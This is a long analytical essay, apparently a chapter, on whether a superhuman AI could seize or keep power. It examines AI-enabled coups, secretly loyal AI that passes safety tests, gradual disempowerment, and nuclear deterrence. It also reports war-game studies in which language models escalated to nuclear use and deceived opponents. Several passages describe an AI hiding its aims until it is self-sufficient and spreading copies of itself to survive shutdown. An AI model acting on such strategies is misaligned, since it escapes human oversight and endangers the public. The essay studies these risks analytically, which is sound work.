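Some governments already depend on their citizens less than others. A state that lives off exported oil can manage with few taxpayers, and many political scientists think this makes it less answerable to its public. But it still needs people to pump the oil and protect the government, and they can refuse. A state that used machines for both jobs would no longer need those people to obey.

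Under the sorting test, escaping the need for obedience counts mainly as a gain from new means, because even a mediocre strategist with enough robots might escape it, while a brilliant one without robots would not. Strategic skill would matter earlier, in getting people to build the robots and give up control of them.

### Machines in place of workers and soldiers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. People who plan a coup have always needed help from some soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse or warn the government. A leader who replaced them with personally loyal AI systems would not have to recruit anyone.

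Once AI is as good as people at military and government work, rivalry with other states could push a government to adopt it. Somebody near the top could then arrange for the systems to obey one person instead of the law. The systems would not have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the other units stayed in their barracks. An AI with aims of its own could take power the same way without a human leader.

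*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A ruler can motivate a police officer with a pension and the threat of prison but cannot motivate an AI agent this way, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. Automation would also leave the ruler with many redundant and angry citizens. A LessWrong forum commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and cannot easily use people to control it. That would make it very easy for an AI with other aims to take power for itself.

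An AI can be reliable without fearing prison. Whether it obeys depends on how its developers trained it and whether someone has tampered with it. But the commenter's point is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, much as Thieu hesitated to build an army that could overthrow him. It gives the public little comfort, because an AI that stopped obeying the dictator would still control the army.

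### Orders from a familiar office

An AI could also leave officials and soldiers in their jobs and influence the orders they receive. Suppose a minister first asks an AI for advice, then signs documents it drafts, and eventually has no time to read most of them. Civil servants carry out the orders because the minister has signed them. They do not have to accept that an AI has a right to command, or even know that an AI drafted the orders.

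*AI-enabled coups* describes a more deliberate version, in which the head of an AI company trains a system to be secretly loyal to them. The system passes its safety tests, and a government installs it in ministries and the armed forces. If the system also helps train later ones, it may pass on its loyalty.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that a concentration of power does not by itself show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. For example, a court can strike down a decree, and voters can remove the minister who issued it.

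Secret loyalty offers a partial answer, because the system that drafts the decree might also advise the judges and auditors. A government could reduce this danger by buying AI from several independent suppliers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. This protection would depend on the suppliers' systems neither making the same mistakes nor working together.

Borrowed authority also has limits. Officials may change a tax rate without asking why, but an order to arrest the opposition would make many of them check where it came from. The officeholder may rebel too. After the emperor's death, the Spaniards in Peru put Manco Inca on the throne as a puppet, and in 1536 he raised an army and besieged them in Cuzco.

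An AI that works through an office still needs people to obey that office. Working this way gives it time to become less dependent on them, for instance by getting the government to pay for more automation.

### When people hand decisions over

People might give up control without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need human workers, buyers, voters and soldiers. Firms that let AI make decisions may outcompete those that don't, until most people have no wages and little say in the economy. A government that gets its income from automated firms has less reason to care what its citizens want. AI also comes to produce much of what people read and watch, which may make it harder for them to organise against the change.

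Each development can strengthen the others. A government that needs its citizens less may protect automated firms from regulation, and those firms can then pay for more lobbying. In this account, nobody has to plan a takeover, and every AI system may do roughly what its owner asks.

Davidson accepts much of this but doubts the conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that people who stop earning wages can still own shares, land and machines. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can use AI to invest it. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands and sees little reason why they would lose it too. He guesses that a future in which developers get AI to do what people want, yet everyone still loses power, is about a tenth as likely as extreme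 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

How quickly AI systems could catch up with human owners depends on the gap between the growth rates of their capital. Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's capital and AI systems control the other 1 percent, and people's capital grows by 5 percent a year. If the AI systems' capital grows by 10 percent a year, it will catch up after about 99 years. If it grows by 20 percent, it will take about 34 years. If people's AI advisers invest just as well as these systems do, the AI systems' capital will never catch up.

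Owning something is also different from controlling it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not set the rates or decide how to spend the money. Shareholders who cannot follow what their automated firms do might end up in a similar position. They would also depend on a government to enforce their property rights, and if it took their shares, they could not go back to earning wages. Still, English kings lost their power in open conflict. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II fled when an invading army landed and his own officers deserted him.

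In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of serving AI. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and organised conflict. People also respond to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may act long before it could.

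These objections make a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but they do not show that the opposition would win. Jedlička identifies mechanisms without measuring their strength, and some could work the other way. For example, an employer who fears strikes has another reason to buy robots. Davidson suggests that people could deal with the problem as it emerges, with AI's help. But if they waited for clear evidence, they might by then have lost much of their bargaining power, because withholding their labour would no longer have much effect.

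Davidson also tries to make the best case for gradual disempowerment. He imagines many companies selling AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the idea that AI systems deserve to inherit the world. He finds the argument more convincing than he expected, but it still requires AI that is somewhat at odds with people's interests. Researchers with powerful AI would have years to correct that.

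### What machines still need from people

AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and repair. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. Those suppliers need metals, chemicals and power, so they depend on mines, refineries, ports and roads. An AI that controlled every chip factory would still have to keep the rest of this network running.

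Losing some of these inputs would stop an AI sooner than losing others. A data centre without power shuts down when its batteries and fuel run out. A shortage of new chips takes much longer to matter. If an AI has a million working chips and 10 percent of those remaining fail each year, it will still have about 590,000 after five years and 350,000 after ten. A strike by chip workers would therefore have to last for years to stop the AI, while a strike by power workers might take only days.

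Automation has gone furthest where the work is repetitive and engineers have designed the site around the machines. The mining company Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks and trains in north-western Australia from a control centre in Perth, around 1,500 kilometres away. Since the early 2000s, robots at the Japanese company Fanuc have built other robots, working unattended for up to 30 days at a time. In 2025, humanoid robots from the company Figure loaded metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina.

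These examples show that machines can do some of the routine work of mining, transport and manufacturing. They are weak evidence that machines could keep a whole supply chain going, because people still handle many of the repairs, build new sites and deal with surprises. Stronger evidence would be a mine, power station or factory that ran for several years, through breakdowns and floods, without anyone going in. That would still cover only one link in the chain, and an AI would need every essential link to work.

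Suppose keeping an AI running takes 1,000 kinds of work and machines can do 990 of them. If all 1,000 are essential, the people who do the other ten can still shut the AI down by refusing to work. But there are far fewer of them, and an AI could afford to pay them very well.

The remaining essential workers would also be easier to frighten. In the invented example, a strike needed more than 20,000 people to withstand the ruler's punishments. If only 15,000 essential workers remained, a strike would collapse even if all of them joined. An AI would have to punish them without losing their skills, which limits how harsh it could be. Even so, people could lose most of their bargaining power well before machines took over the last essential job.

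### The years of partial dependence

An AI may therefore depend on people only temporarily, and both sides may be most vulnerable as that dependence ends. If the AI alarmed people when it still needed their electricity and repairs, they would have a reason to stop it while they could. It would do better to seem harmless until it could manage without them. People would want to find out its aims before then, because afterwards they could no longer hold it to any agreement.

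This is a commitment problem. An AI might sincerely promise generous treatment in return for more factories and robots, but these would remove people's ability to punish it for breaking its word. A cautious public would refuse, or demand a safeguard that would still work after the AI became self-sufficient.

The change could also come faster than people expected. If robots can do 0.1 percent of the essential work and their capacity doubles every year, they will be able to do about an eighth of it after seven years and all of it after about ten. Anyone who judged the danger by the share of work already automated might conclude there was plenty of time. But the doubling could slow down, because robots that build robots still need ore, power and land, and new mines and power lines take years to build.

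Better planning skill would help an AI choose which dependence to remove first, but the AI would still have to wait for construction, just as Luuk's best agent had to wait for physical tests.

### Would a predatory AI leave people at work?

An AI that no longer needed people's consent might still want what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies the economics of predatory rulers to an AI that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

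If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by letting it happen, the AI will buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so an AI that wants them to stay will take less from them.

Thompson then removes the rivals. People cannot escape, but if the AI takes everything, they have no reason to produce much next year. It may gain more by taxing them, as Mancur Olson, the economist whose work Thompson draws on, argued about secure dictators. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later year if it does so, and *T* what it gets each year from a tax that leaves people a reason to work. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. The *discount factor*, δ, measures patience. It is the value today of one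 unit of income a year from now, and it lies between 0 and 1. The AI will tax people if:

T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

The left side is the present value of taxing for ever, and the right side is the value of taking everything at once and living off what remains. The condition simplifies to:

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

With invented values of S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI will tax if δ is at least two-thirds.

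| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of taking everything | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | Takes everything |
| 0.67 | About 120 | About 120 | Nearly indifferent |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | Taxes |

Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that developers who give AI short-term aims, hoping to make it less interested in power, might make a powerful AI more predatory.

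An AI's patience also depends on how secure its control is. An AI that expects a 40 percent chance of losing control each year should value next year's income at no more than 0.6 times the same income today, however long it could live. At that value, the AI in the example would take everything. The incentive to treat people moderately may therefore be weakest during the transition, when people or rival AIs could still overthrow it.

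In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough for themselves, so there is little to steal, and a reasonably patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. But in this model the AI can only steal, trade or leave people alone, while the occupations Liberman studied suggest that it could also force them to work. People would also have to coordinate to hold back production, as strikers do.

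Thompson recognises that an AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient one would feed, heal and educate its slaves if this raised their output. Even if his argument succeeds, people may have no freedom, and the AI would have a reason to keep them productive only while their work was worth more to it than the resources they used.

### When human labour adds nothing

The assumption that T is greater than s depends largely on the value of human labour. Thompson expects an AI that has taken everything to get less each year than it would from tax, because people produce less. But suppose machines on the seized land can make the AI 50 units a year, more than the 40 it could have collected in tax. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything is now worth 550, while taxing is still worth 400. Greater patience no longer protects people, because a patient AI gives more weight to later years,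 when machines earn it more than a tax would.

Thompson's answer is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might mine zinc more cheaply than people do, but its computing power could be more valuable for designing new machines, so it would leave the mining to people.

That argument works while computing power and robots are scarce. If the AI can build another robot cheaply, it doesn't have to give up its design work to mine zinc. Suppose a robot can do a miner's daily work for $5, while the miner's food, housing and energy cost $20 a day. The AI would pay at most $5 for the work, which is not enough to live on, and it might prefer to use the miner's land and energy itself. Comparative advantage means that some trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts and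 ploughs after lorries and tractors had spread, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about three million in 1960.

An AI with no use for human labour might still leave people alone, either because it cares about them or because it wants so little that the land and energy they use are not worth taking. Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in people's resources but harms people as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could offer it something in return for stopping, and that they would try harder to find a way to do so if the damage were greater. Trying harder would not help unless they had something the AI wanted. If they could still damage it, they could offer not to.

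## Would deterrence hold against a superhuman strategist?

People who could still damage an AI, or a country that used one, would have something to bargain with even if they were sure to lose a war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling called this the *power to hurt*. Unlike brute force, it works only if the other side wants to avoid the pain. For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's soldiers before it could do much harm to the cities behind them. Nuclear missiles removed that step, so a country that has them can destroy the winner's cities even if it loses every battle.

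A *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, limits what a stronger opponent can gain by fighting well. Suppose an AI strategist raises a government's chance of conquering its rival from 60 to 99 percent, and the rival would answer conquest by destroying 20 of the government's cities. By making conquest more likely, the strategist also makes the loss of those cities more likely.

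Carrying out such a threat would be pointless revenge, since it could not save a country that had already lost. Schelling thought the threat could work anyway, because a government can make an uncontrolled war more likely without promising certain war, then wait for the other side to lose its nerve. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this a balance of nerves rather than a balance of power. He noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but that the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough to risk escalation.

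Nuclear deterrence protects only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war for. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival. They expect a country with a large lead in AI to win such proxy wars more often, even if it never dares to invade a nuclear rival. A superhuman strategist could therefore gain a good deal of control while deterrence still held.

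### Why rational opponents fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so it is puzzling that they don't agree on the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why even rational governments may fail to do this. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to keeping an agreement. He thought disputes over things that can't be divided were a less important reason, because governments can usually trade something else.

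Suppose countries A and B both claim territory worth 100. A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war and would lose 10 in the fighting whoever wins, so it expects a net gain of 60 from war. B has a 30 percent chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting if it is well prepared or 30 if it is not, so its expected net gain is 20 if well prepared and zero otherwise.

A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B is badly prepared. If A demands 79, B will accept in either case. If A demands 99, only a badly prepared B will accept, and A's expected gain is:

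0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 60 = 89.25

So A demands 99 and accepts a one-in-four chance of war. B can't prevent this by saying it is well prepared, because it would say the same if it weren't.

An AI would remove this cause of war if it could tell from A's intelligence reports how well B had prepared. A would demand 79 from a well-prepared B and 99 from a badly prepared one. A would never have to fight, and its expected gain would rise to 94.

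Now suppose both sides know that B is well prepared, but A is growing stronger and will have a 95 percent chance of winning next year. The territory is worth 100 in total, with 10 coming this year and 90 later. By next year, B would expect to lose more from war than it gained, so it would have to hand over everything. B therefore fights today, because it expects 20 from war and can count on at most this year's 10 from peace.

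Both sides would have preferred a permanent agreement that gave A 70 and B 30, but A can't commit to keeping it once A is stronger. Better estimates don't solve this problem, because B's forecast is already correct when it decides to fight.

An AI whose abilities were growing quickly would put everyone else in B's position. A skilled strategist might still find a solution, for example by giving B a fortress or an ally that kept next year's odds the same as today's. But A would then have to give up some of its future strength, and an actor that wanted complete control would have little reason to do that.

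### Why weak states refuse strong ones

Strong states often threaten much weaker ones and get nothing. The political scientist Todd Sechser offered an explanation in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). A government that gives in to a threat shows that it yields to pressure, and a powerful challenger can come back for more. The challenger could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return. But it can't tell how much its target fears later demands, so it tends to offer too little.

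Suppose a government would lose 10 by giving in to a demand and 25 by resisting. If it expects no further demands, it will give in. If it expects three more of the same size, giving in to all four would mean losing 40, so it will resist. The same demand might therefore succeed if it came from a weaker neighbour that could not repeat it.

In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union demanded that Finland hand over land near Leningrad and lease it a naval base, and offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, partly because it feared more demands would follow. The Soviet army attacked, and Finland lost more land than Moscow had first asked for but remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

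Sechser tested his argument on a list of more than 200 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Challengers with more military power were less likely to succeed, after he controlled for other differences. The list is unavoidably biased because a very strong state may get its way without threatening anyone. The recorded threats may be the ones that were always likely to meet resistance.

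Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same list to study nuclear weapons in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). Compellent threats succeeded about 20 percent of the time when the challenger had nuclear weapons and 32 percent when it did not. After allowing for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They argue that a nuclear weapon is a poor tool for seizing disputed land, and that using one to punish a minor refusal would do the user far too much harm. Matthew Kroenig, however, found that in crises between two nuclear-armed states, the one with the larger arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted. Kroenig counted which state came out ahead in a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure, whether the target did what it was told, is closer to control.

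If Sechser is right, a government facing an obviously superior AI would have more reason to refuse its first demand than if the AI were only slightly stronger. The AI could try to look weaker than it was, or present each demand as the last, but either tactic would work only while people believed it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems handle threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. The models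 played 21 games with 329 turns in all, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win and loss counts exclude three games in which a model played against itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

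Deterrence mostly failed. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly. Two copies of Claude that considered each other's threats highly credible began using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Payne concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it.

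The rules explain at least some of this. Territory shifted towards whichever side chose the more extreme action, so the rules rewarded escalation. Nuclear exchanges destroyed military forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won, which removed most of what makes a second strike frightening. The instructions also warned the models that backing down would be disastrous and, in one scenario, told them that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. He expected newer models to replace the three in the study before long, and developers have since released them.

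League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they set no goals in the first two versions of the game. In those versions, the two countries avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, the analysts told that country to settle the border dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

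Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training text is the cause. Strategists have published a great deal about threats and resolve, but much less about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Panda and Reddie also argue that such games are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

Another experiment removed any possibility of retaliation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise the only nuclear-armed country on the last turn of a board game, with instructions to win. When that country was already certain to win without a strike, GPT-5.2 launched one in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched one when the same instructions were in Japanese, but most of the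 other models behaved almost the same in both languages.

These experiments provide little evidence about a superhuman strategist, which might foresee the counter-escalation that the models in Payne's games kept provoking. But they show that one model's restraint can depend on the goal, the deadline and even the language of the instructions. A government that had watched an AI act cautiously in one crisis could not safely assume it would in the next.

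### Can a skilled deceiver make a promise?

The models in Payne's games also deceived one another. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. Once it escalated to the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had said it would, and its opponents did not adapt, although they could see its record. For most of one game, GPT-5.2 signalled stronger action than it took. On the last turn, Gemini cited this habit and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched several nuclear strikes.

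People who knew about such behaviour would have a reason to discount an AI's good record. Suppose they think there is a 70 percent chance that a promise is sincere, and that a clumsy liar gives itself away 60 percent of the time. If they question a clumsy negotiator and notice nothing wrong, they should raise their estimate to about 85 percent:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.85

A perfect liar shows no signs of lying, so if they question one and notice nothing wrong, their estimate should stay at 70 percent. An honest AI with the same ability to deceive would face the same doubt. Greater skill at persuasion could therefore make an AI's promises less useful to it, at least with people who understood how skilled it was.

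People can still trust an AI that is skilled at lying while it has more to gain by keeping its word, but an AI that was about to become self-sufficient would soon lose that reason to be honest.

A commitment that other people could check would not depend on the AI's reputation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney raises the possibility that a government could write into its AI's rules that the system must never help to overthrow a foreign government, and must block attempts to build another system without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much. Other governments would also need to know that the system followed the rule. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody yet has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. Even if inspectors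 examined one copy of an AI and found nothing wrong, they would still have to establish that no other copy was in charge.

What an AI can do is easier to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a known building, and several governments could share control of its power supply. In the example of A and B, such limits would address the commitment problem directly, because B has no reason to fight today if A can't become much stronger by next year. An AI that accepted these limits could make better bargains, but it would have less chance of taking control later. The AI whose promises people most needed to check would therefore be the least willing to accept the limits.

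### Defeating a second strike by strategy

An AI would not need anyone to believe its promises if it could help a government disarm its nuclear rivals. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the interview with Winter-Levy, describes three broad ways to do this. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop the surviving missiles.

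Whatever the method, it would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one:

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none get through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attack that is 99 percent effective would be a great success in almost any other kind of war, but in a nuclear war the attacker would probably still lose at least one city. In practice, the attack's failures would not be independent of each other. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could miss every warhead on it.

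An attacker could get some of what it needs by using existing means more skillfully. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. An AI that reviewed them all might find mobile missile launchers that people had missed. This would count as skill under the sorting test, because the AI would be working from the same data. Rivals might not notice the improvement, since it wouldn't require building anything they could see.

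He and Lalwani still think that second-strike forces would probably survive. Submarines are quiet, the oceans are enormous, and seawater blocks most of the signals that could reveal a submarine's position. Defenders can also respond cheaply by adding decoys, covering roads with netting or moving their launchers more often. The attacker would have to be certain that it had overcome every countermeasure, and it could not rehearse the attack on the real target. A president might also refuse to risk the country's cities on a computer's prediction that the attack would succeed. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it.

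The defender could also change its rules for launching. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a threatened government might give more officers the authority to launch, or build a system that retaliates automatically. Either step would make a disarming strike harder, but it would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if the AI never found a way to win.

A strategist might do better by never provoking retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a government with a large lead in AI that asks its rival for one small concession at a time, each too minor to justify nuclear war. The government might also use propaganda to convince the rival's leaders that resistance was hopeless. But nobody can be sure how much a given leader will tolerate, as the essay acknowledges, and some may react violently to a minor insult. According to the essay, leaders with their own AI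 advisers would probably be much harder to manipulate. Sechser's argument implies that leaders who recognise the pattern also have a reason to resist the next small demand instead of waiting for a large one.

### Defeating a second strike by invention

The strongest argument that a second strike could fail relies on new and cheaper equipment. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country could then afford much larger networks of satellites, underwater drones and missile defences.

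His argument depends on how much each side has to spend to counter what the other buys. If a missile costs $1 million and intercepting it costs $10 million, the retaliating country can overwhelm the defences cheaply. If interception costs $100,000, the defender has the advantage, but that would require a hundredfold fall in the cost of interception. The tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile, which might be enough for a much richer country to defend itself.

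Even a tenfold fall in cost would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examines the accounts of two satellite launch companies, which spent 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 or 22 percent on administration. If AI made both free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so launches would be two or three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks such cuts are realistic because design and testing account for much of the price of components. A device that helps a satellite work out which way it is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

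*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more doubtful about missile defence. It estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably stop a single North Korean missile, because the US can't know in advance where the missile will come from. Even at $100,000 each, the interceptors would cost more than $160 million, and a rival could launch many missiles from the same area at once. But defences would only have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. If an attack on the launchers stopped 99 percent of warheads and the defences stopped 90 percent of the rest, together they would stop 99.9 percent, the figure in the table, with an 82 percent chance that nothing got through.

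Both sides agree that the result depends on whether defenders can adapt as quickly as attackers improve. Large satellite networks and missile defences take years to build, and rivals can watch the progress. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time. China could use that time to improve its forces, because it has its own AI industry. The essay describes Russia as more vulnerable because, despite its large arsenal, it has almost no ability to compete in AI.

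Beliefs about this race may affect governments before anyone wins it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, change the risks countries will take when they add AI to their nuclear systems. A government that expects to lose its second strike in five years is in B's position. It may build more missiles, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or act while its threats still work.

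On balance, the evidence suggests that a superhuman strategist could not disarm a large nuclear power with today's equipment. A country with a long lead in AI-driven research and production would have a better chance, especially against a rival that could not match it. Under the sorting test, most of that gain would come from new means.

### An AI with copies and no population

So far we have assumed that the AI works for a country whose leaders want their cities to survive. Retaliation can deter those leaders even if the AI advising them doesn't care what happens to anyone. If the AI had instead taken over the government and were using it for its own aims, a threat against the cities would deter it only if it wanted something from the people who lived there.

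Suppose an attack would gain its planner 100 if it worked and lead to retaliation if it failed. A government that would lose 1,000 in the retaliation should attack only if the chance of success is above 91 percent. An AI that would lose only 50 should attack if the chance is above 33 percent. The AI could be a worse strategist than the government and still be harder to deter. One comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an AI might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy was completely destroyed, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild.

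An AI acting alone, without a state, would have no cities to lose, so people would have to threaten its computers, its electricity or whatever it was trying to achieve. Storing copies of itself would give it some protection. If it had copies at 20 sites, and people had an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one survived. But a surviving copy would still need computers and power, so retaliation might set its plans back by years. That delay would matter much more to an AI in a hurry than to a patient one.

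People might also hesitate to carry out the threat, because shutting down power stations and data centres on a large scale would harm hospitals, banks and homes, and the AI would know this. Before acting, people would have to establish that the AI was responsible for what had happened, which would be harder than tracing a missile to the country that launched it.

Deterrence requires a promise as well as a threat. Schelling pointed out that a warning to stop or be shot works only if the person expects not to be shot after stopping. Once people discovered that an AI was seeking control, they would want to switch it off whether or not it backed down. If the AI expected this, their threat would give it no reason to stop. To deter it, people would have to convince it that it would keep something it valued if it gave up. They might find it as hard to make that promise believable as the AI would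 find it to convince them that it would behave well.

An AI acting alone would have a similar weakness at first. It would have no second-strike capability of its own, so people could attack it without fear of nuclear retaliation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rather stop a dangerous AI before anyone finishes building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. They expect a great power to fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone. It could then sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on data centres or their power supply. If every government expected such sabotage, none would gain by racing ahead.

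The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear second strike punishes an attack after it has happened. Sabotage is meant to prevent the rival from ever gaining the advantage, so it doesn't depend on the rival fearing punishment. The logic is the same as in Fearon's commitment problem, with the weaker country in B's position.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using China as the country that feels threatened and the United States as the leader. He gives each a rough probability:

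| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. The result would be 39 percent if each estimate were ten points higher and 15 percent if each were ten points lower.

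Many criticisms concern timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI projects grow gradually. The leading country could add computing power a little at a time, with no single step that clearly calls for sabotage. A sudden breakthrough might also come too quickly for rivals to notice. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would fire. A government could also begin with minor sabotage to show how seriously it took the danger.

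Sabotage might fail, too. The leading country could move its computers underground or spread its AI training over many sites, although Delaney thinks this would be slow and expensive. China might hold back because it feared American retaliation or expected to catch up by copying American systems. The United States might decide that China was bluffing. Any of these mistakes could lead to the war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

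Delaney lists what governments could do to make MAIM work. They could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and leave them open enough for rivals to see what was happening inside. But weaker security would make it easier for criminals or other governments to steal the AI. China would probably have to limit its own AI as well, since Washington would be unlikely to accept sabotage from a country that was racing ahead. Each government would then need a way to check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

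The threat also becomes much weaker if the project succeeds. Pimpale argues that a lagging country has to act early, because by the time its rival's lead is large enough, the rival will already have trained very capable systems. A government can sabotage a few large data centres, but finding every copy of a finished AI would be much harder. MAIM could therefore influence the governments and companies that decide whether to build a superhuman strategist, but would offer little protection against one that had already spread.
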